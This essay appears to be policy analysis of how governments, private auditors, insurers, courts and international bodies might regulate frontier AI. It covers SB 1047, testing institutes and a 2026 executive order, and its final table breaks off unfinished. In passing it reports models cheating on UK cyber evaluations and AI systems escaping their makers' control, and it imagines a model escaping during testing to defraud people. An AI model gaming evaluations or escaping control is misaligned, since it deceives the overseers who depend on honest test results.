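In the replies to Tabarrok on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, said that supporters of regulation know it often misfires but think the world is in even more danger without it. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that he had seen little writing on how capture might itself increase the danger. He said that people who put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 percent had been natural allies of those who put it above 80 percent, but that the second group now wanted rules he thought could cause a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarianism or by putting AI in the hands of governments that were worse than companies at making it safe. Another commenter said that nearly all the policy people he regularly spoke to had considered these possibilities.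 Ngo accepted this, but said he meant that he had seen little sustained analysis of them.

Some advocates have since argued that the best modest policies, such as outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, have positive expected value even if nobody can be sure how they will turn out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs $1 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by one in 10,000. On average it saves 10,000 lives a year, at $100,000 each, which is cheap. If there is a 40 percent chance that the rule increases the risk by the same amount instead, the average falls to 2,000 lives saved. If that chance is above 50 percent, the rule on average causes more deaths than it prevents. Huge stakes make a small reduction in risk valuable, but they are not evidence that a rule reduces risk at all, which was Ngo's point. An audit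 requirement seems unlikely to lead to totalitarianism, so the argument is stronger for modest rules than for government control of AI development.

Doubts of this kind can also become a reason to reject every real proposal. Salib (2025) is sceptical of AI regulation in general. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, he was nevertheless puzzled by writers who agree that AI could cause large disasters and that targeted rules are necessary, yet oppose the targeted bills that legislators introduce.

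Expecting capture can change which policies someone favors, as it did for Kokotajlo. He told Ngo that he had thought capture was the most likely outcome, and that this made him seriously question whether their work was helping. The main proposals at the time relied on testing models and adding safeguards when the tests found danger. He expected large companies to bend such rules until any pause applied to everyone except them, and said this disillusionment was part of why he left OpenAI. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do and to publish their reasons for thinking them safe. Outsiders could then judge those reasons without relying on a regulator.

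Kokotajlo was also drawn to a complete pause because a simple rule is harder to capture than a complicated one. Many supporters of testing feared the same catastrophe, so his fear of it does not easily explain why he preferred a pause. Ngo also distrusted governments, but his distrust made him warier of strong regulation, perhaps because he was less sure that AI would end in disaster without it. Kokotajlo did not expect to get a pause, because he thought the corporations were powerful enough to prevent it.

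## Can private auditors, insurers and courts stand in for a weak regulator?

Kokotajlo expected regulators to be weak, so he wanted simpler rules. Others accept that rules for AI will be complicated and want to move most of the technical work out of government, to private regulators, insurers or courts.

### A market in regulation

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, find two faults in current methods. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn a goal such as fairness into technical requirements quickly enough. They therefore rely on standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards, and so private people end up settling political questions. The public can't easily check the results either. The pair paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that one international body had produced by mid-2022, under a licence that barred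 them from sharing the texts. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They first published their alternative in 2019, and it works like this:

1. Government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Government licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits. Each must show that its methods achieve the outcome.
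3. Every company in the field must buy oversight from one of them. It can choose which one, and can switch later.
4. The private regulator writes rules, monitors the company and penalises violations. It might also build its own tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions.
5. Government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

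Private regulators must all reach the same outcome, so they are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. Hadfield and Clark hope the profits will draw investors and engineers whom a public agency could not attract.

They apply the plan to the risk that frontier models help someone make a biological weapon. Developers would have to hire a licensed firm to attack their models to find weaknesses. A government expert group would license only firms whose tests justified "high confidence" that a model gave no such help, and would keep revising the standard for "high confidence". METR and Apollo Research already do related work inside AI companies, but only with the companies' permission.

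Government would still need its own experts to measure outcomes, money for oversight, the willingness to revoke licences, and rules to stop one private regulator from dominating the market. Hadfield and Clark say that their plan cannot make an unwilling government regulate, but that it could make the job easier, because officials might watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Poorer countries could save effort by relying on regulators that richer countries had already vetted. But there are only about five frontier AI companies, so officials would have no fewer organisations to watch at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators. Their plan therefore seems better suited to banking or hiring software than to the systems that safety advocates fear most.

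### Oversight in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball adapted the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under his voluntary scheme, a government commission would license private bodies to publish safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits, which seek compensation for wrongful injury, over harm caused by users who misused their models. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for instance if one escaped during internal testing and began defrauding people.

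Ball thinks the British and American AI safety institutes hired the experts they needed. His doubts about government concern money, technology and political pressure. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American controls on exports of AI chips. Both parties often supported its work, yet Congress underfunded it and it relied on outdated computer systems. He expects philanthropists to fund private bodies more reliably.

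| | Regulatory markets | Ball's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes | No, but those that do gain protection from some lawsuits |
| What must government judge? | Whether private regulators achieve the outcome it set | Whether private bodies are technically able, independent and diligent |
| What can government threaten? | To suspend or revoke a private regulator's licence | To revoke a private body's licence, which ends the protection of every developer it certified |
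| What happens if government does this badly? | Private regulators can sell leniency | Developers can gain protection without taking more care |

Ball intends the shared loss of protection to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, since one developer's disaster could expose them all to lawsuits. He calls this a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct. A commission might hesitate to use it, though, if doing so would expose half the industry to lawsuits over one body's mistake.

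### Who pays the auditor?

Under both plans, companies choose and pay the people who check them, which invites capture even without lobbying. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies that rated their mortgage-backed securities. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

Hadfield and Clark discuss this case and blame the lack of oversight. American law shielded the rating agencies from liability for mistaken ratings, and no government body formally supervised them. They give a similar account of the Boeing 737 MAX, the airliner that crashed twice after Boeing had certified much of its own work. The Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes. They reply that in a regulatory market, officials would measure what each private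 regulator achieved and could close it down. Private regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheated, and companies' fees would cover some of the cost.

Officials can probably judge private auditors by their results when harms are common. If cars certified by one auditor crash twice as often as the others, officials will soon notice. Results are much less informative about rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict auditor keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and a lax one lets it rise to 2 percent. The strict auditor has about a 95 percent chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, and the lax one has about a 90 percent chance. Officials could therefore learn almost nothing from five years without a catastrophe about which auditor was stricter. They would have to judge the auditors' methods directly, perhaps by trying to break the safeguards on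 certified models themselves, and they would need much of the expertise that private regulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Rivalry could also make matters worse, because an agency that wants a bank's business has a reason to please the bank. Ball suggests requiring staff at the private bodies to give up their investments in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience. These rules would weaken personal ties to the industry, but the private bodies would still depend on developers for business.

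### Courts and insurers

A court decides liability after the harm has occurred, when it can hear evidence about what happened, what the developer knew and what a careful developer would have done. The prospect of paying damages should also make companies take precautions.

Ball thinks tort liability works well for many uses of AI but badly for frontier development. Only about half the money that American courts award in tort cases reaches the victims. Most cases are dismissed or settled, so they set no precedent, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, makers of vaccines and aircraft struggled to find affordable insurance, and sometimes any insurance, because their liability was uncertain. Ball also compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks a general-purpose technology like AI needs similar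 protection.

Anthropic took nearly the opposite view in 2024. It argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from planning an attack on its machine, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help, and so should have a duty to try. Anthropic's reasoning seems better suited to models that developers run on their own computers, but Ball's position is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't see what they do.

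Liability fails for a different reason when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. For simplicity, assume an insurer pays first, the company pays the rest until its money runs out, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payout.

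| Whose losses? | Most they could lose | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| The company's, without insurance | $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| The company's and its insurer's, with $20 billion of cover | $30 billion | $150 million | No |
| The company's and its insurer's, with $50 billion of cover | $60 billion | $300 million | Yes |

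Without insurance, the company rationally skips a precaution that society should want, because bankruptcy limits its losses. In this example, compulsory insurance solves the problem once the cover exceeds $30 billion, but only if the insurer can tell that the precaution halves the risk and lowers the premium to match. Car insurers learn which precautions work from millions of crashes, whereas an insurer of frontier AI would depend on the same immature tests as a regulator. Government would also have to make the insurance compulsory, decide how much cover is enough and check that the insurer could pay. No amount of cover would help with a disaster that killed most of humanity.

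The same limit weakens Ball's framework, because a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe benefits less from protection against lawsuits over one, and so has less reason to fear losing that protection.

### California's SB 1047

California legislators had to choose between these tools in 2024, when they considered Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill originally would have created a new state regulator, but later versions relied more on auditors and the attorney general. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The last of these was worried about a few companies controlling computing power and large models.

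The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed the March version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that performed similarly. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, such as enabling a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. A developer that could not rule them out could still train the model, but it needed strong security, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

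A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology would review developers' yearly certifications, issue guidance, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general on violations. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. Courts could also disregard a company's legal structure if the company had arranged it to avoid liability and the structure would block the recovery of penalties. The state could then collect from affiliates, but only as much as the whole group had.

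Doubts about expertise arose early, and the first response was to seek more expertise. The committee's staff thought the subject's complexity might make independent audits and more resources for the division critical. The Future of Life Institute asked legislators either to let the division audit developers or to require audits by people the division had certified. A later version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, included outside audits and put the division under a Board of Frontier Models.

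Anthropic (2024) drew the opposite conclusion in a letter of 23 July, which offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic opposed letting the state sue over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. It saw a substantial risk that state agencies would "simply be wrong" about what prevents catastrophes, and noted that the agencies had never developed a frontier model. It also reported a worry that the division might harm developers because of its opinions or "political agenda", which is a doubt about the division's trustworthiness more than its skill.

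But the letter also admitted that Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it. If even the developers did not know what worked, hiring better officials would not have answered the objection.

Anthropic wanted legislators to abolish the division. Companies would publish safety plans and decide what went into them. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company had no plan, didn't follow its plan or lied about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer was liable. A large developer could probably pay for a $500 million disaster, so the threat of liability might deter it from risking one. The threat would be a weaker deterrent for the largest disasters, because the developer couldn't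 pay for them in full, as in the numerical example.

Legislators accepted much of this in August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that they removed the division, moved some of its functions to the Government Operations Agency and replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones. They also removed a provision letting the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurs, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024). Audits and the Board of Frontier Models stayed in the bill.

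The attorney general still had a large role. Developers would submit their safety plans to the attorney general's office, which could hold them liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) noted that the attorney general could also still ask a court to order a company to stop before any harm occurred. The company now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It remained uneasy about the audits, partly because the Government Operations Agency would set binding requirements for the auditors.

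The amendments left enforcement to the state's lawyers but removed the specialist division that would have advised them. LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* reports that Ari Kagan, a cosponsor, thought losing the division weakened the bill but still supported it.

Doubts about competence were only one reason for the changes. Wiener told KQED that he made them largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor while the state faced a huge budget deficit. Pluribus News noted that removing an agency would probably also make the bill cheaper.

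| Decision | Reasons people gave | Did they doubt the regulator's competence? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic cited inexperience and possible political motives. Wiener cited the deficit and the bill's chances | Anthropic did |
| Limit lawsuits before harm | Anthropic said officials could be wrong because nobody had established best practices | Partly, but the doubt applied to everyone |
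| Replace criminal penalties for false statements | Critics feared that prosecutors would misuse them | No, they feared abuse of power |
| Veto the bill | Newsom objected to which models it covered and wanted rules based on evidence | No |

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules that could adapt to new evidence. He accepted that California might have to act alone, wanted clear and enforceable penalties for bad actors, and did not say that the state's officials were unfit to regulate AI.

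Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became California's transparency law. According to the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, removing independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said that it relied on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 had relied on "prescriptive technical mandates". In 2026, Illinois required large frontier developers to undergo audits.

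## Can governments be made competent before they regulate?

Private auditors, insurers and courts all seem to need a fairly capable government behind them. Some people who worry about advanced AI have concluded that governments should start by educating themselves. They think money and practice can fix officials' ignorance, and they would prefer that this happen before anyone writes strict rules.

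### Measuring AI from inside government

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed an early version of this idea in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge, and Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who also proposed regulatory markets. They wanted governments to measure AI continuously, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. Officials mostly convened experts when a question came up, which was slow. Facial recognition and deepfakes caught governments off guard, even though researchers had been developing the technology for over a decade.

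Whittlestone and Clark's best example of what officials could do was a test of facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that several companies' commercial systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems, found significant demographic disparities and published 1,200 pages of supplementary technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to do this kind of testing continuously, follow scores on standard research tests, and track who was using large amounts of computing power, which could give early warning of powerful new systems.

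Whittlestone and Clark thought government could hire outsiders for some of the work, but they wanted it to keep control and do much of the measuring itself. That way it would gain staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments. They also saw that the plan might fail if the measurement body had no connection to the officials making decisions, so they suggested starting with small projects that met a clear policy need.

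The access Whittlestone and Clark proposed for officials now looks too limited. They expected officials to test only what an ordinary customer could buy, and did not ask for access to companies' internal systems. That is enough for a biased face scanner, which does its harm after someone buys it, but not for a model that might be dangerous before its release.

### Three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark predicted three consequences if governments did not monitor AI. The first was that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release harmful technology, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a government in something close to that position. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary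 pact, but his administration has not said how it will monitor them. It is harder to confirm that companies are exploiting the lack of monitoring, because a company that loses control of its own system may be as surprised as the government.

The second prediction was that governments would know less and less compared with companies, be surprised by new systems, and respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Anthropic's Mythos model did surprise Washington in April 2026, and President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models within two months. But the order set up a voluntary scheme, and Congress has still passed no law on frontier AI, so the surprise has led to very little lawmaking so far.

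There is better evidence that AI rules have been imprecise. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared official AI policies from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of technical research. Many of the rules depended on tools that did not yet exist. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with standardised methods, but for many kinds of risk nobody had developed a test. American and European rules required developers to tell the government about very large models, but governments had no way to verify whether somebody was training one. Haste is a poor explanation for these gaps, since the AI Act took three years to pass. Officials with more expertise might have noticed them, but would still have needed researchers to fill them.

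The third prediction, that private interests would fill the gap with measurements that served narrow commercial purposes, seems about half right. Private testing has grown, but some of the best-known testers are nonprofits such as METR. They depend on companies mainly for access, though Anthropic can also require METR to redact its public reports.

These predictions are hard to judge because Whittlestone and Clark were predicting what would happen if governments ignored their advice. Britain and the United States partly followed it by each setting up an institute to test frontier models.

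### Prepare now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turned the case for measurement into a general strategy. They wanted governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend freely on becoming able to regulate well. The argument has four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
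3. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Institutions capable of that oversight take years to build.

Their proposals follow from these. Companies would report safety information to government and publish some of it, and auditors would later check whether the companies followed their own policies. Employees could warn officials about dangers without losing their jobs. Agencies would decide which models count as frontier models, because they can update a definition faster than a legislature. Government would test models itself, set security standards for AI companies and recruit more experts, perhaps including a reserve of private specialists to call on in an emergency. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had chosen a federal approach.

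California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, has been cited as a warning about writing fixed definitions into law. Its final version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million threshold.

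Winter and Bullock make two main arguments against strict licensing now. One is that governments are very bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete, and rules like this are hard to change once passed. The other is that restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the danger, since authoritarian states would keep developing it. They add that even people who want stricter rules should support their proposals in the meantime, because these can pass.

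They also reject leaving AI to the market. They expect AI with military importance comparable to that of nuclear weapons to need some regulation, since hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. Companies answer to their shareholders, and a voluntary standard cannot bind a company that ignores it. A government that has not prepared might also respond to a crisis with much harsher rules than it needs.

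If governments are bad at forecasting because technology is hard to forecast, a well-staffed agency will be bad at it too, so the argument against licensing does not depend on today's officials being unusually ignorant. Winter and Bullock mostly hope for officials who can react well, so their plan relies on a clear signal arriving while there is still time to act. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, where smaller incidents are likely to come before larger ones, but much less reassuring to someone who fears a sudden and permanent loss of control. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect when a specified event occurs, which would help only if legislators choose an event that comes early enough.

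Their view of cost is also open to question. They argue that the stakes are high enough to justify paying for a policy even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted. That works if waste is the worst that can happen. But a more capable government could also do more damage, and they accept that this should seriously limit its powers. They left broader emergency powers off their list, partly because of a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

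### Two testing institutes

The British institute, UK AISI, is the best evidence that a government can acquire expertise quickly. It opened in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 leading models about two years later, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The comparison below draws on UK AISI, ABC News and a legal analysis by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

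| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Expertise | More than 100 technical staff | A "significant concentration of technical expertise", in Davis Wright Tremaine's words |
| Access to models | Before release, through cooperation with companies | Before release, through voluntary agreements |
| Leadership in late 2026 | A permanent chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth | No permanent director |
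| Publication | Mostly private at first, now regular public reports | Reports stopped appearing by August 2026 |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Later work by UK AISI compared downloadable models with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. In cyber skills, two recent downloadable models were similar to the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This suggests that if a government refused to license a model because of its hacking skills, a downloadable model might match it about half a year later. The delay could be longer if developers of downloadable models learn from the closed models that companies release.

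UK AISI has also learned about the limits of testing, reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. An official who only read companies' test scores might not know to look for cheating. The British and American institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, a downloadable model, and found that it was behind the leading closed American models in cyber skills.

Still, the British institute is not a regulator. It tests models because companies let it, and it cannot stop a release. By contrast, the EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but a small evaluation unit. Winter and Bullock say that slow recruitment and political pressure to balance the nationalities of staff make it harder for the EU to hire experts.

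The American centre has had a worse year. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST in temporary charge (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cybersecurity chiefs, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. Whittlestone and Clark had worried about a measurement body being too far from power, but the American centre may now be too close to it.

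Congress has supported the centre more in principle than with money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many top technical experts the centre could hire.

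Politicians chose the centre's directors, set its budget and decided whom it reports to. None of these setbacks happened because its staff lacked skill. A government can build competence in a few years, as Britain did, but the next leaders can neglect it or use it for other purposes.

### The June 2026 order

The American government has since given much of the work of judging frontier models to another agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Within the same 60 days, agencies also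 had to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission before release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, says that a May draft allowed up to 90 days of access and that some people in the industry had pushed for 14. The final figure looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long a good test takes. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

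The order's trigger requires officials to measure what a model can do, which advocates of compute thresholds considered too difficult for most regulators. That choice is less surprising given that the officials work for the NSA, which has studied cyberattacks for decades. "Government" can be too broad a word in these arguments, since one agency may have skills that another lacks. But relying on the NSA makes it hard for outside researchers to check whether the tests are any good, because the process is classified. By September, the White House had not published the voluntary framework either.

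The order partly fits Winter and Bullock's strategy, because it builds expertise and leaves Congress free to require licences later. But it covers only cyber skills, and companies can decline to take part. The administration was still studying the wider problem in the autumn. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, writes that a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

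### Who reads what companies disclose?

Government can also learn about AI by requiring companies to disclose information. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency rules, which require companies to publish information, from reporting rules, which require them to send it to an agency in confidence. Outsiders can help examine what companies publish, but companies cannot safely publish trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

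Three American states have relied mainly on making developers publish information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

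In California, the incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is used to handling disasters but not to evaluating AI models. A short reporting deadline is useful only if the person who receives the report knows what to do with it. Officials also cannot tell from reading a company's framework whether the company follows it, a problem the audits in Illinois should help with.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. The EU could fine a company with $500 million in revenue up to €15 million. Embarrassment may do more than the fines to make companies comply, but only if somebody reads what they publish.

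Winter and Bullock approve of the state laws partly because they expect little of state governments, which they say generally cannot store and use detailed confidential information securely. They would give that job to the federal government. Their fears about AI are the same in both cases, but they recommend different tools for the two governments, partly because they think the federal government is more capable. This is good evidence that beliefs about competence influence the choice of tools. Their other reason is that much of the confidential information would be of little use to a single state.

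The EU asks developers for more information than the states do. Under its code of practice, a developer writes a detailed safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it, and sometimes has to send both to the AI Office. This gives officials much better information, but a small staff has to understand it.

Employees can also tell officials what a company has left out, though the law protects only some of them. SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risk only if they come from employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing such risks. Other protections often cover only reports of lawbreaking. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a model as skilled at hacking as Mythos without warning would probably have been legal. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report specific and substantial dangers even if no one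 has broken a law.

### Unable or unwilling?

All these plans assume that ignorance is a large part of the problem. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) goes further and argues that the US government must also start using AI itself, or it will fall too far behind companies to respond effectively to the dangers AI creates.

Some safety advocates think politicians could already write adequate rules but don't want to. They thought SB 1047 was competent enough, and it failed anyway. They also worry that a government that depends on AI products will be more reluctant to restrict the companies that make them. Hiring technical experts might not help either, if people who build AI tend to be less keen on regulating it.

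A more competent government might make people more willing to regulate AI, since many oppose regulation because they expect government to botch it. But this is a slow way to get a law passed, because agencies would have to improve and the public would then have to notice. Vaintrob thinks good regulation requires both competence and willingness, and that the United States is not on course to have the competence.

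A reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required very little government competence, and it failed for other reasons. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to send safety test results and security details to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the rule's use of a law meant for defence production, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

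The EU's problem looks more like inability than unwillingness. It passed a demanding law and began to enforce it, but has struggled to find staff and still lacks technical standards. Private employers can pay many times what governments do, so the EU would have some trouble hiring even if it were fully committed. But it also decides how much to pay its experts and how quickly to hire them, so it is hard to separate the two explanations completely.

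The distinction matters for advocates with limited time and money. If a government is willing to regulate but lacks expertise, they should help it recruit staff and develop tests. If it is capable but unwilling, ministers might ignore the reports of even a better testing institute. In the United States, unwillingness seems to be the larger problem at the moment, but a sudden crisis could make politicians willing within weeks, and the main shortage would then be expertise. This is a good reason to build expertise even under an uninterested government.

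### Is there enough time?

Winter and Bullock say that institutions take years to build, so governments should start immediately. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems very soon could agree about how long it takes but conclude that the institutions will come too late.

If performance doubles every eight months, as in the British figures, it will be about 23 times higher after three years. An agency that spent those years preparing for today's models would then face very different ones. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because only some skills improve that fast and an agency that tests each new model learns as it goes. Britain's institute did that and was useful within two years, but it had money, political support and companies willing to cooperate. A government without those would probably take longer.

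Testing institutes also take less time to build than regulators. Whittlestone and Clark's measurements need researchers and computers, while a licensing agency needs those plus legal powers, appeals procedures and standards that will survive a challenge in court. So a government that starts now might soon know that a model is dangerous but have no legal way to stop it. Slowing AI development would give the government time to build a regulator, but it would need some of those missing powers to impose the slowdown.

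## Why do some safety advocates turn to international bodies?

Some safety advocates want an international body because they think the main obstacle to restraining AI companies is competition between countries, and that no government can solve this problem alone, however well it regulates. A government could hire excellent regulators, protect them from capture and still decide not to restrain its companies, because restraint might only give another country the lead.

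Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, want to stop everyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to make it safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that the United States could achieve little by pausing alone, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

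### How this differs from doubting a regulator

Katja Grace's game, in which each player does best by copying the other, helps to show why a competent national regulator may not be enough. Suppose that neither player knows what the other will do, and that p is the chance that the other builds dangerous AI. With Grace's invented payoffs, building gives an average result of −1 − 5p and holding back gives −10p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is below 0.2, which means a government must be more than 80 percent sure that its rival is holding back too. Hiring more experts for its own regulator would do little to make it that sure, but inspectors in the rival's data centres might.

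People who believe that rival governments will not stop racing to build AI may support or reject international control, depending on what harm they expect from the race. They will want to win it if they think it is mainly a contest for wealth and power, but will want a treaty to end it if they think it could kill everyone.

The case for an international body is also stronger for some rules than for others. A country that makes developers publish safety reports gives up little of its lead, so it can act alone. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not matter much for rules based on liability or company reports. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI agreement, thinks a country needs assurance about its rivals when it wants to slow or stop development for a long time.

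### Four designs

Supporters of an AI inspection agency usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, expressed support for a similar body for AI in 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a treaty to halt dangerous AI development.

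Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) prefer a body that inspects governments. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, they propose an International AI Organization that would certify that a country regulates its civilian AI developers to an agreed minimum standard. Each country's own regulator would deal with the companies, which should reassure countries that fear inspectors will take their companies' secrets.

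The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If American officials find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can ban its airlines from the United States. Under the AI version, member countries would refuse to import goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Certification could require a country to adopt these bans. Governments normally have to act together to enforce international rules, but under this requirement a government that dropped the bans alone could lose its certification and face them itself.

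A joint laboratory, often compared to the European physics laboratory CERN, would let countries develop advanced AI together instead of racing. It would end the race only if members also limited their own projects, which they would need a way to verify. Scher and colleagues object that nobody knows how to align superintelligence with human values, so a shared project could fail as badly as a private one. They would consider a globally monitored project later, as one of the conditions for lifting a halt.

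| Design | What members must accept | Who acts against a violator |
|---|---|---|
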